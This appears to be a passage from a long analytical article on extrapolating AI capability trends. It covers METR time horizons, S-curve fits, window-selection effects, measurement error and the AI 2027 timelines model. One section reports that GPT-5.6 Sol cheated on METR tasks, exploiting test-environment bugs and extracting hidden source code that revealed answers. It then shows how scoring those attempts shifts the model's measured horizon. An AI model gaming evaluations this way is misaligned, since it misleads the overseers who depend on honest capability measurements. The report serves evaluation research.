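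The two-component model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and levels off afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 was therefore far above this forecast too. The predicted slowdown is harder to check because the METR chart that Nguyen and Fithian analysed in October 2026 still ended with Mythos Preview in May, before the two forecasts diverge. In addition, any levelling off above 16 hours on that suite could come from a shortage of long tasks rather than from the AI systems.

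### Can a series of S-curves look exponential?

Ge and colleagues prove a more general result about technologies that multiply one another's effects. They take k components, each following a logistic curve of the same steepness, with inflection points spaced evenly at a distance α of at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα).

Here x is time and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the standard logistic curve.

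Before the first inflection, every component is growing roughly as e^x, so their product grows as e^(kx). Once a component is well past its inflection it stays close to 1 and adds no further growth. After j of them have levelled off, the other k − j still grow, and the product grows roughly as e^((k−j)x). When all of them have levelled off, so has the product. Between the first inflection and the last, the theorem gives approximately

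f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).

The logarithm of this is a parabola that bends downwards, so the theorem describes growth that slows throughout the middle period. The slowing can be hard to see when there are many components. With ten, each one that levels off reduces the growth rate by only a tenth of its original value, and a short stretch of the curve would look like a straight line on a log scale. With three, the doubling time becomes one and a half times as long as soon as the first component levels off.

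Growth stays exponential only if new components arrive as fast as old ones level off. Astral Codex Ten describes the world airspeed record this way. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved until they reached their limits, and a better technology replaced them. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology.

METR's doubling times get shorter with each later starting date. A fixed set of components cannot produce this speed-up, though a new component such as reasoning can. The disagreement is then about whether another advance of similar size will come before the gains from reasoning run out. Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the technology.

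For someone with no such knowledge, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, a trend that has run for T years has an s/(T + s) chance of ending within the next s years. Counting seven years of rapid progress since 2019, he gets a 22% chance that it ends within two years. But the starting date is also a free choice. Counting from the start of the faster trend in 2024, the chance is close to 50%.

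### Assuming a ceiling for RE-Bench

Some quantities have a ceiling that an analyst can estimate without using the trend. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the paper behind the AI 2027 dates, uses such a ceiling in the second of its two forecasting methods. That method starts by forecasting when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the best human on each task would average about 1.5. The best AI score at the time was roughly 0.6.

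They fitted a logistic curve to the record scores over time. They set the floor at zero and drew the ceiling from a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.25. The curve reached 1.5 during 2026. They reported that the ceiling mattered little, because moving it by 0.25 moved that date by only about half a year.

The blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, pointed out that this test covered only ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25, all comfortably above the target. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach 1.5. If the growth rate in the equation stays fixed and the score starts from 0.6, the wait changes as follows:

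| Ceiling | Time to reach 1.5, compared with a ceiling of 2.0 |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | 12% shorter |
| 1.75 | 26% longer |
| 1.67 | 42% longer |
| 1.55 | About twice as long |
| 1.4 | Never |

When titotal let the data choose the ceiling, the fit put RE-Bench close to its maximum already. Titotal did not believe this result and offered it as evidence that a logistic's ceiling is mostly impossible to predict from data alone until the inflection has clearly passed. The human scores show that the free fit is wrong, since one human run in ten scored above about 1.22. Lifland and Jurkovic were therefore right to bring in outside information. (In the end the forecasters set the dates in their simulation by judgement, not from this curve.)

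But the outside information Lifland and Jurkovic cite suggests a lower ceiling than the one they used. They averaged the midpoints of the estimated ceilings for the individual tasks and got 1.67, which is below their range of 1.75 to 2.25. With a mean of 2.0, about 2% of the ceilings drawn are too low for the curve ever to reach the target. Lowering the mean to 1.67 and keeping the same spread raises that share to about 25%.

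## How much does the trend depend on where the data start and which models are included?

An analyst who chooses a straight line still has to decide which models to fit it to. For METR's time horizons, the starting date matters most. Moving it from 2019 to 2024 more than halves the doubling time and makes the forecast date for a one-month horizon almost a year and a half earlier. Fitting only record-setting models, or only one company's models, changes the result much less.

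### One threshold, three starting dates

METR's doubling times of January 2026 were 196.5 days for models released since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. Counting forward from Claude Opus 4.5, with its horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, gives these dates:

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Line from 2024 | Line from 2023 | Line from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.0 | February 2027 | September 2027 | July 2028 |
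| Working year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | December 2027 | December 2028 | July 2030 |
| 125 working years | 15.5 | August 2029 | June 2031 | March 2034 |

The doubling times of the fastest and slowest lines differ by 108 days, so the gap between their forecasts is about three and a half months for every doubling needed to reach the threshold. The gap is 18 months for a threshold of one working month, two and a half years for a working year and more than four and a half years for 125 working years.

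METR corrected its horizons in March 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the old method penalized steep success curves, which made 50% horizons too long for strong models and too short for weak ones. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. A 20% cut would delay the date when horizons reach one month by about one month on the fastest line and two months on the slowest. It would also flatten the lines slightly. The post gives no new doubling times, but the line from 2024 climbs about eight doublings, so lowering its end by a third of a doubling would lengthen its doubling time by only about 4%, a much smaller effect than the choice of window has.

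Short windows are also more sensitive to changes in the measurements. On METR's original task suite, the same three starting dates gave doubling times of 195.8, 165.3 and 108.9 days. The new suite shortened the last two by about a fifth and left the first almost unchanged. It lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised those of newer models. GPT-4 is the first point in the window from 2023, so it has the most influence on that slope, but it has little influence in the window from 2019 because it is near the middle.

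### How METR's paper handled the speed-up

In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on tasks of a minute or longer. The horizon doubled about every six months across all nine models, but about every three months across the 2024 models alone. They concluded that no extrapolation from these data would be robust. They then wrote 66 short tasks, some taking a person only a second or two, to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the trend back to 2019. The longer trend gave the 207-day doubling time.

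The paper still reports several shorter doubling times. A fit to models from 2023 to 2025, without the very short tasks, gives 172 days, which Kwa and colleagues consider within the margin of error of 207. A fit to 2024 models with the short tasks included gives 143 days, compared with three months from the exploratory data. The two fits to 2024 models differ by more than a month and a half because they use somewhat different tasks and models.

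Kwa and colleagues used the long window for the one-month forecast. Their central date is mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 according to the paper's closing summary, or to mid-2031 according to its introduction. To see how far noise could move the date, they perturbed the data 10,000 times for each source of error, for example by resampling the tasks, runs or models. The doubling time was rarely much longer than eight months, so the interval stayed narrow.

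A separate forecast from the 2024–2025 trend puts half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026. Changing which years are fitted therefore moves the central date by about two years, as much as the width of the 80% interval.

Kwa and colleagues had a reason to take the speed-up seriously, because scatter alone would put o3 that far above the long-run line only about six times in a thousand (p = 0.006). They recommended a formal test for a change in slope if the fast growth continued. In the later note on the limits of time horizons, one of the main authors still stood by METR's long-run doubling time of six to seven months and a one-month horizon in 2030.

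### Did the pace really change in 2024?

A forecaster who starts the data in 2024 assumes that something changed around then and that the change will last. One plausible cause is reinforcement learning, in which developers have a model attempt tasks and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. Kwa and colleagues suggest that developers' growing use of it to train models for long sequences of actions may explain the faster growth. They expect this training to keep raising the growth rate, but they also say the first gains may have been the easiest, in which case growth will slow again.

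Time horizons on other benchmarks have grown at similar rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimates horizons from nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons were doubling every two to six months, so a four-month doubling time on METR's own tasks is not unusual. But METR warns that companies can easily train models on tasks that are cheap to score, and that people may tend to build benchmarks in areas where progress is about to happen. These biases could make progress look fast on all the benchmarks at once.

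The 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 also fits the faster line better. Starting from o3's 121 minutes on the newer suite, doubling every four months gives about eleven hours by February 2026, while doubling every 207 days gives about five and a half. But the slower line is too low by only about a factor of two, which is roughly the uncertainty in a single model's horizon.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* has the most explicit test for a change in the trend. It uses Epoch Capabilities Index scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fits a straight line and a line with one bend to the 17 models that set a new record. Of the 5,000 dates tried for the bend, 8 April 2024 left the smallest squared error. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

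The bent line has more parameters than the straight line, so Epoch compared them using AIC and BIC, which penalize each added parameter. Lower scores are better. The bent line had an AIC of 43.6, compared with 48.8 for the straight line, and a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4. When Epoch resampled the records 2,000 times, the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

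The evidence for a bend is moderate. Epoch converts the difference in AIC into a ratio of 13.5 to 1 in favour of the bend, but AIC penalizes parameters too lightly when there are only 17 points. The standard correction for small samples reduces the ratio to about 4 to 1, or about 2 to 1 if the size of the noise counts as a parameter, as it usually does. Even the corrected score treats the bend's date as one ordinary parameter, although Epoch searched 5,000 dates for the best one. Even if the true trend were perfectly straight, noise would make some date look like a bend, and the search would find it.

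The data establish the speed-up more firmly than its date. Epoch's 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend. Epoch did not compare the bent line with smooth exponential growth, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single bend.

Analysts also disagree about when the pace changed in METR's data. Epoch AI dates the change to October 2024 and estimates that the pace rose by 40%. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a fit that puts the change in February or March of that year. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so a change in October would fit the view that reasoning models caused the speed-up, but a change in February or March would be too early. The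 LessWrong discussion also notes that several models without reasoning training lie on the faster trend.

The exact starting date matters less on Epoch's index. A later Epoch AI analysis that starts in September 2024, with the first reasoning models, finds a rise of 14 points a year, close to the 15.5 Epoch found when starting from April. An analyst who doesn't know what caused the recent pace on that index can therefore still be fairly confident about it, but will find it harder to judge how long it will last.

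### The case for a longer record

A recent window contains fewer models and covers a shorter span of dates, and both make the slope less certain. Suppose developers release models at even intervals and an analyst keeps only the last third of the period. The standard error of the slope then becomes about five times as large (3√3, to be exact). METR's models cluster in recent years, so its loss of precision is smaller, but the last two years still give a much less certain slope than the whole record. (Critics of AI 2027 objected when one of its graphs left off METR's early points.)

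*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the trend in METR's chart is visible over several years, but that the measurements are too noisy to show it over shorter periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was clearly stronger, yet METR's confidence intervals for the two overlap substantially. This argument is slightly too strong, because METR's errors are partly shared between models, so the separate intervals overstate the uncertainty in a comparison.

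Errors in the lengths of long tasks are harder to dismiss. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates are systematically too long, the newest models' horizons are too, and some of the 2025 speed-up is an artefact. METR's note credits this point to Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author. Such errors would affect the long-run slope much less, because METR's tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000.

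The longer history of training compute gives some support to each side. *AI and Compute* (2018), by Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI, found that the compute used in AI training had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Six more years at that rate would have multiplied it by about 2.4 million. Kwa and colleagues give growth of at least 10,000-fold for the six years or so after GPT-2, so the extrapolation would have been too high by a factor of at most about 240.

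An analyst who distrusted every recent acceleration would also have made bad forecasts, because some accelerations last. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla and colleagues found that compute began to grow faster around 2010, when deep learning took off. The faster growth continued. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues fitted a line to Epoch's data on 47 frontier models from September 2010 to August 2024 and found that compute doubled every 5.3 months (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 5.5). A forecast made in 2015 from a line starting decades earlier would have been much too low.

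That narrow interval excludes both OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months and the 6 to 10 months that Kwa and colleagues take from Sevilla and colleagues. The estimates cover different years and may define a leading model differently, and the interval does not account for either difference.

An analyst can also project the recent pace over the near future without assuming that it will last. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* treats the fast trend as evidence that artificial general intelligence may be about three years away. But it predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Companies can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute budgets only while it is a small share of those budgets.

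Suppose horizons double every 88.6 days until the end of 2026 and every 196.5 days after that. Starting from Opus 4.5, they reach a working month in March 2027 and a working year in February 2029. If the 88.6-day doubling time continued instead, they would reach a working month one month earlier and a working year more than a year earlier. The recent window is therefore easier to defend for thresholds only a few doublings away.

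### Record-setters, one developer or every release

METR fits its trend to frontier models, and its cross-domain study keeps only models with a longer horizon than any before them. This makes sense for forecasting what the best AI will be able to do. But a model can set a record partly because its measurement came out high by chance, and this becomes more likely as METR tests more models. METR's original results include two models from 2023 and 17 from 2025. Luck could therefore inflate the later records more, which would make the slope slightly too steep.

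O'Neill and colleagues made a more arbitrary choice when they projected AI capabilities to 2030. They fitted METR's 80% horizons using only the models whose names contain the string "gpt", which left 10 of the 32 models. This filter removes o1 and o3, although OpenAI made both and both set records. It keeps gpt-oss-120b, an openly released OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of 42 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for GPT-5, which came out the same week.

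The filter hardly affected the estimated doubling time, which is about seven months with the 10 selected models and 6.8 months with all 32 (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 7.8). The selected models range from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, so they cover the whole period and most of the rise in horizons.

The choice of models matters somewhat more over a shorter window. The next table shows ordinary least-squares lines fitted to different groups of the models released from 2023 to November 2025, using METR's 50% horizons from the original suite, as listed by Epoch. The fits use METR's release date for GPT-4o and leave out GPT-3.5, which METR dates to 2022. The dates for a one-month horizon come from extending each fitted line.

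| Models included | Number | Doubling time | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setters | 14 | 166 days | July 2028 |
| Every model METR tested | 30 | 158 days | August 2028 |
| All OpenAI models | 12 | 173 days | November 2028 |
| Names containing "gpt" | 8 | 184 days | March 2029 |

The first row agrees with METR's figure of 165 days. Including every model makes the line slightly steeper but lower, at about 127 minutes in November 2025 instead of 184. These effects nearly cancel, so the one-month date moves by only about a month. Across all four rows, the doubling time varies by 26 days, whereas moving the start from 2023 to 2024 changes METR's figure on the same suite by 56 days.

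The forecaster must also choose where to start extrapolating. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on this suite, well above the trend line for record-setting models. Starting from Opus 4.5 instead of the line moves the projected date of a one-month horizon from July 2028 to March 2028.

Leaving out models distorts a trend most when they fall near the start or end of the data. In its cross-domain study, METR compared two sets of scores on the AIME, a school mathematics contest. One set showed faster growth, probably because it lacked models from early 2024. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the earliest score is from Claude 3 Haiku, a small model. METR thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have done much better, so the trend there may start too low and rise too steeply.

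METR's chart has also had gaps at its recent end. Its results page, as updated on 8 May 2026, listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measured horizon. If a line is fitted only to record-setting models, a missing model changes the slope only if it would have set a record. Its absence can then also make a later model count as a record when it otherwise wouldn't.

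## Are the plotted points themselves the result of choices?

Yes, each point on METR's chart is an estimate that depends on which tasks METR chose, its figures for how long people take to do them, and the curve it fits to the results. Other reasonable choices usually change a model's horizon by less than a factor of two, which shifts a forecast by less than one doubling time. An error that grows as models improve affects forecasts more, because it changes the slope of the trend.

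### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks: 66 very short ones, 157 from a collection called HCAST and 5 from RE-Bench. They form about 80 families of similar tasks. A model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a logistic curve that falls as tasks get longer:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and σ is again the standard logistic curve. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. METR fits each model separately, picking the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

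The same two parameters give the horizon at any other success rate. At 80%, it is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 has an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6, so its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. (The 80% horizons that Moss disputed come from this formula.)

Tasks in one family tend to resemble each other, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a family with one task, not 16 times. METR calculates its uncertainty interval with a bootstrap, which redraws families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

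*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that interval as 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Its fitted curve still predicts about a 37% success rate on 30-hour tasks. The suite has nothing longer, so METR never observes the lower part of the curve.

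### Other curves for the same results

In March 2026, Alexander Barry tried eleven alternatives to the standard curve for METR to see how much the horizons depend on the method. One uses the same slope for every model, others allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, and several smooth the success rates without assuming an equation. Opus 4.6's horizons varied most because it was closest to the upper limit of the task suite. Its longest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times its shortest, and its 80% horizon varied by a factor of two. For recent models, the alternatives shortened the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

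The standard curve tends to give longer 50% horizons because it assigns almost no probability to failure on very easy tasks. Models do sometimes fail such tasks, and a few failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Barry demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon is 9 hours instead of 12. Its 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours. The penalty on steep slopes that METR removed that month had inflated recent 50% horizons in the same way.

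Barry tested how well each curve predicts by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results from the other families. The logistic curve with a single slope for all models did best, though several others came close. His figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 on that curve, a third less than the published value.

METR had practical reasons for its simpler method. In the note on the limits of time horizons, METR's Thomas Kwa says that the team wanted a method people could easily understand and had too few tasks to fit many more parameters. Reproducing the results, including the intervals, already takes around 300,000 fits.

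### Which tasks, and how long are they?

Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. In one test, he removed the 34 tasks whose statements and solutions are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, which contributes only five tasks. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one task that Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed, and every attempt at another that Opus 4.5 had passed 25% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on public tasks, which would have been an obvious explanation. Barry suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

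*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on LessWrong, makes a similar point about the original suite. The best models' horizons were between one and four hours for most of 2025, and only 14 tasks were of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon METR put at 59 minutes, passed about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours but none at tasks of two to four hours. Only six tasks were in the two-to-four-hour range, and most of them were cybersecurity contests. The topics of HCAST tasks are public, so a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on such contests, perhaps without intending to.

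The bootstrap intervals account for some of this, because they show how the horizon changes when METR resamples its tasks. But they cannot show how a model would do on kinds of tasks the suite leaves out, such as work a computer can't grade.

The intervals also don't account for error in the human times. Typically about four people attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has no usable times for 29% of tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those. Barry calculated from tasks with more than one measurement that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four.

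With errors this large, the tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter than METR thinks, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up in that group. Barry tried two corrections. Capping all task lengths at 8 hours shortened recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. The second correction, called SIMEX, adds extra noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. It suggests that frontier models' 50% horizons should be about 30% shorter, although Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

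These are his results for Opus 4.6, using METR's standard curve unless the table gives another:

| Change to the method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope for all models | About 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally stay within METR's intervals. That is true here, but the interval is very wide, and every change in the table shortens the horizon. With the last row's restrictions, two other curves he tried give 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes, just below the interval's lower end. An analyst could therefore defend a horizon for Opus 4.6 of less than half the published one, about one doubling lower on the chart.

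### When the model cheats

How individual attempts are scored can matter far more than the choice of curve. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

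METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting a cheating attempt as a success can overstate a model's ability, but counting it as a failure can understate that ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding such attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

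The first and last values differ by a factor of about 24, or 4.6 doublings. If a forecaster extrapolated from this model alone, the choice of rule would move the date for any threshold by 13 months at a doubling time of 88.6 days, or by two and a half years at 196.5 days. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That judgement is sensible, but it cannot be used as a new test of the trend because it is partly based on the trend.

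METR believes the wording of a task and the instructions to the model can affect how often it cheats. If newer models cheat more, the standard rule will lower the newest points relative to the older ones and make progress look slower than it is. The corrections to task lengths would also lower the newest points, but because those points are now too high.

METR has since used other tests as well. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

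### A curve with a flat stretch

Nguyen and Fithian, who found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, replaced log t in METR's equation with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They required only that difficulty never fall as human time rises. All 26 AI systems share this spline, but each has its own ability. Barry had also tried splines, but he fitted a separate one to each model, and they performed no better than the shared-slope logistic.

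Nguyen and Fithian also built a more elaborate model, in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty and repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same result. The data support the second feature. If attempts were independent, about 60% of sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at eight tasks.

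To compare the methods, they divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both of their models beat the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures used to score the predictions. Much of the improvement came from six AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, inside the flat stretch. Some of those systems' new horizons lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new success curves are nearly the same.

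The flat stretch therefore has little effect on the latest horizons but a large effect on those from the GPT-4 era. This matters most for trends that start in 2023 or 2024, because their first points are in that range. The long-run trend starts with GPT-2, at about two seconds, so it is less affected.

Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth in METR's chart. Neither their success curves nor METR's use release dates, so the straight line in a plot of the horizons against time is an empirical finding.

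They also found that the chart may plot something slightly different from its label. Their second model estimates each system's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After a simple rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own model's horizons do. So METR's chart could be a good record of ability even where its conversion into minutes is wrong, but forecasting the date of a one-month horizon requires the conversion to be right too.

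### Does the exponential come from the scale?

Models' overall accuracy on the task suite rises much less dramatically than their horizons. *How to game the METR plot* calculated horizons from each model's overall accuracy, the list of task lengths and one fixed slope, ignoring which tasks the model had passed. These horizons also formed a straight line on a log scale. The post suggests that the logistic curve makes this trend almost inevitable.

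The exponential trend appears even without the logistic curve. A METR employee, commenting on the post in a personal capacity, replaced the curve with a straight-line relation between success and log time and still got exponential growth. Another commenter estimated success near each task length without assuming any overall curve, and got a similar trend with wider intervals. The METR employee attributed the exponential mainly to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a log scale and models' raw scores rising at a roughly constant rate.

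Task lengths from one second to 30 hours span 16.7 doublings. If the tasks are spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling contains about 6% of them. As a model improves, it passes the short tasks before the longer ones, so its horizon doubles with every 6 percentage points it gains in total score.

Actual scores are close to this pattern. A commenter on the same post gives overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's horizons for them on the original suite were 94, 137 and 289 minutes, so the horizon tripled while the score rose by nine percentage points. Progress in 2025 therefore looks steady on a chart of scores but explosive on an ordinary chart of horizons.

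Neither chart shows how much more capable the models became. A percentage score depends on which tasks the test includes, and adding a hundred easy ones would raise every model's score. The horizon is measured in hours, which have a meaning outside the test. But exponential growth in hours does not imply exponential growth in usefulness or intelligence, just as an exam candidate who scores 75% is not obviously three times as able as one who scores 66%.

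One of the people who built the suite defended the log scale in the comments on *How to game the METR plot*. They argued that a complex task often consists of several simpler ones, such as driving to the shop, shopping and driving back on a grocery trip, so each step up in complexity would multiply the time a person needs. The commenter also would not be surprised if doubling the horizon made people only about 1.2 times as fast on tasks much longer than the horizon, because someone still has to find and fix the AI's more complicated mistakes.

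The choice of scale is therefore harmless if a forecaster only wants to know when AI will pass half of METR-style tasks of a given length. To forecast a broader milestone, someone must also decide what task length corresponds to it, and the straightness of the line on METR's chart doesn't help with that decision.

### Errors in level and errors in slope

METR's main defence is that errors in the points matter much less than errors in the trend. Suppose every horizon is too long by a factor k. On a log scale, this moves the whole line up by log₂(k) doublings and leaves the slope unchanged. The corrected date for any threshold is then later by

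delay = doubling time × log₂(k).

Even if every horizon is ten times too long, correcting the error delays the forecast by only 3.3 doublings, which is ten months at a doubling time of 88.6 days and 1.8 years at 196.5 days. METR's paper makes the same argument and concludes that, in under a decade, AI agents would still be able to do many software tasks that take people days or weeks.

Many of the choices behind the human times are roughly of this kind. METR estimates that using the arithmetic mean of people's times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%, or a third of a doubling. METR also ignores people's failed attempts. Counting them as evidence that a task takes longer would lengthen the horizons. If these changes affect short and long tasks alike, they would barely change the slope.

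The defence fails if k grows with the horizon. The next table shows how much later than the original forecast each threshold would arrive, counting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes. It uses the trend that starts in 2024, which spans about eight doublings and has a doubling time of 88.6 days. In the "growing" columns, the first horizons in the window are correct and the error increases steadily to the stated factor at the end.

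| Threshold | Twofold error, constant | Twofold error, growing | Tenfold error, constant | Tenfold error, growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 3 months | 5 months | 10 months | 27 months |
| Working year | 3 months | 7 months | 10 months | 34 months |
| 125 working years | 3 months | 10 months | 10 months | 49 months |

A constant error delays every threshold equally, but an error that grows over time makes the measured trend too steep and so delays distant thresholds more. If the error grew tenfold over the eight doublings, only 4.7 of them would be real, and the true doubling time would be 152 days.

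In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's errors do grow in this way. Most of the people METR timed had little experience with the specific task they were given. When METR compared such people with the maintainers of its own code, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin expects experts to save a lot of time on long tasks but little on very short ones, which nobody can do much faster. Replacing the recorded times with experts' times would then compress the range of task lengths and flatten the trend.

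This mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence of how large its effect is. A comparison on a few issues in one organization's code cannot show how the experts' advantage changes between one-minute and ten-hour tasks. Witkin also cites some evidence that points the other way. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Fixed delays like these inflate the measured times of short tasks proportionally more than those of long ones, which makes the measured trend too shallow.

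Barry's noise correction is better evidence of a growing error. It hardly changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 36%, or 0.64 of a doubling. If an error of that size had built up steadily over eight doublings, the true doubling time would be about 96 days instead of 89. That would change the forecast much less than Witkin's argument could, and less than moving the start of the data from 2024 to 2023.

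Measurement error affects the long-run trend less, because that trend spans about 13 doublings from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. Even if the error grew from nothing to tenfold over that span, almost ten doublings would remain, and the doubling time would rise from 196.5 to about 262 days. The trend would then reach a time horizon of one working month in late 2031 instead of mid-2028. Witkin's conclusion that nobody can draw anything meaningful from the data is therefore too strong. METR's claim about the next decade would still hold with an error that large, although a forecast for a particular year would not.

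An error can also grow because the tasks become less like real work as models improve. Naam found slow growth on OpenAI's internal tasks, which suggests that this gap is widening. If it keeps widening, the horizon for real work doubles more slowly than the one on METR's chart, and better estimates of METR's points would not reveal this difference.

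## What did the timelines model behind AI 2027 assume, and what did critics find?

The model extended METR's time-horizon trend, but the forecasters used their judgement to decide how sharply the trend would bend upwards and how much AI would speed up AI research. Those two decisions largely determined the model's dates. In 2025 critics found a coding error and several weak assumptions. The corrections moved one version's median date from August 2027 to November 2029, although none of them came from a new measurement of time horizons.

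### The target and the two methods

The model forecasts when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder for its own use. By Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, a company has one when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, each of which finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks include implementing experiments but not deciding which to run.

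The forecast uses two methods. In the first, time-horizon extension, the forecasters choose the time horizon a superhuman coder would need and extend METR's trend until it reaches that horizon. In the second, benchmarks-and-gaps, they use a logistic curve with an assumed ceiling to estimate when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, then add time for further obstacles, such as large codebases and vague instructions. Both methods run thousands of simulations, each of which draws a value for every uncertain input and calculates a date. Half of the simulations give a date earlier than the median.

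Forecasters who agree on a method can still get very different dates from it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project, endorses the second method in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*. Its median was 2032, while Lifland's was December 2028 and Jurkovic's was 2027. Nobody had data on most of the obstacles that remain once AI can do month-long coding tasks. Jurkovic's central estimates for these obstacles add up to 17 months of progress at the 2024 pace, Lifland's to 25 and FutureSearch's to 62.

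Most of the argument has been about the first method, which is simpler. These are its inputs:

| Input | Central value | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Present horizon at 80% success | 15 minutes | None |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Horizon needed (Lifland) | 10 working years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon needed (Jurkovic) | 1.5 working months | 16 hours to 2 working years |
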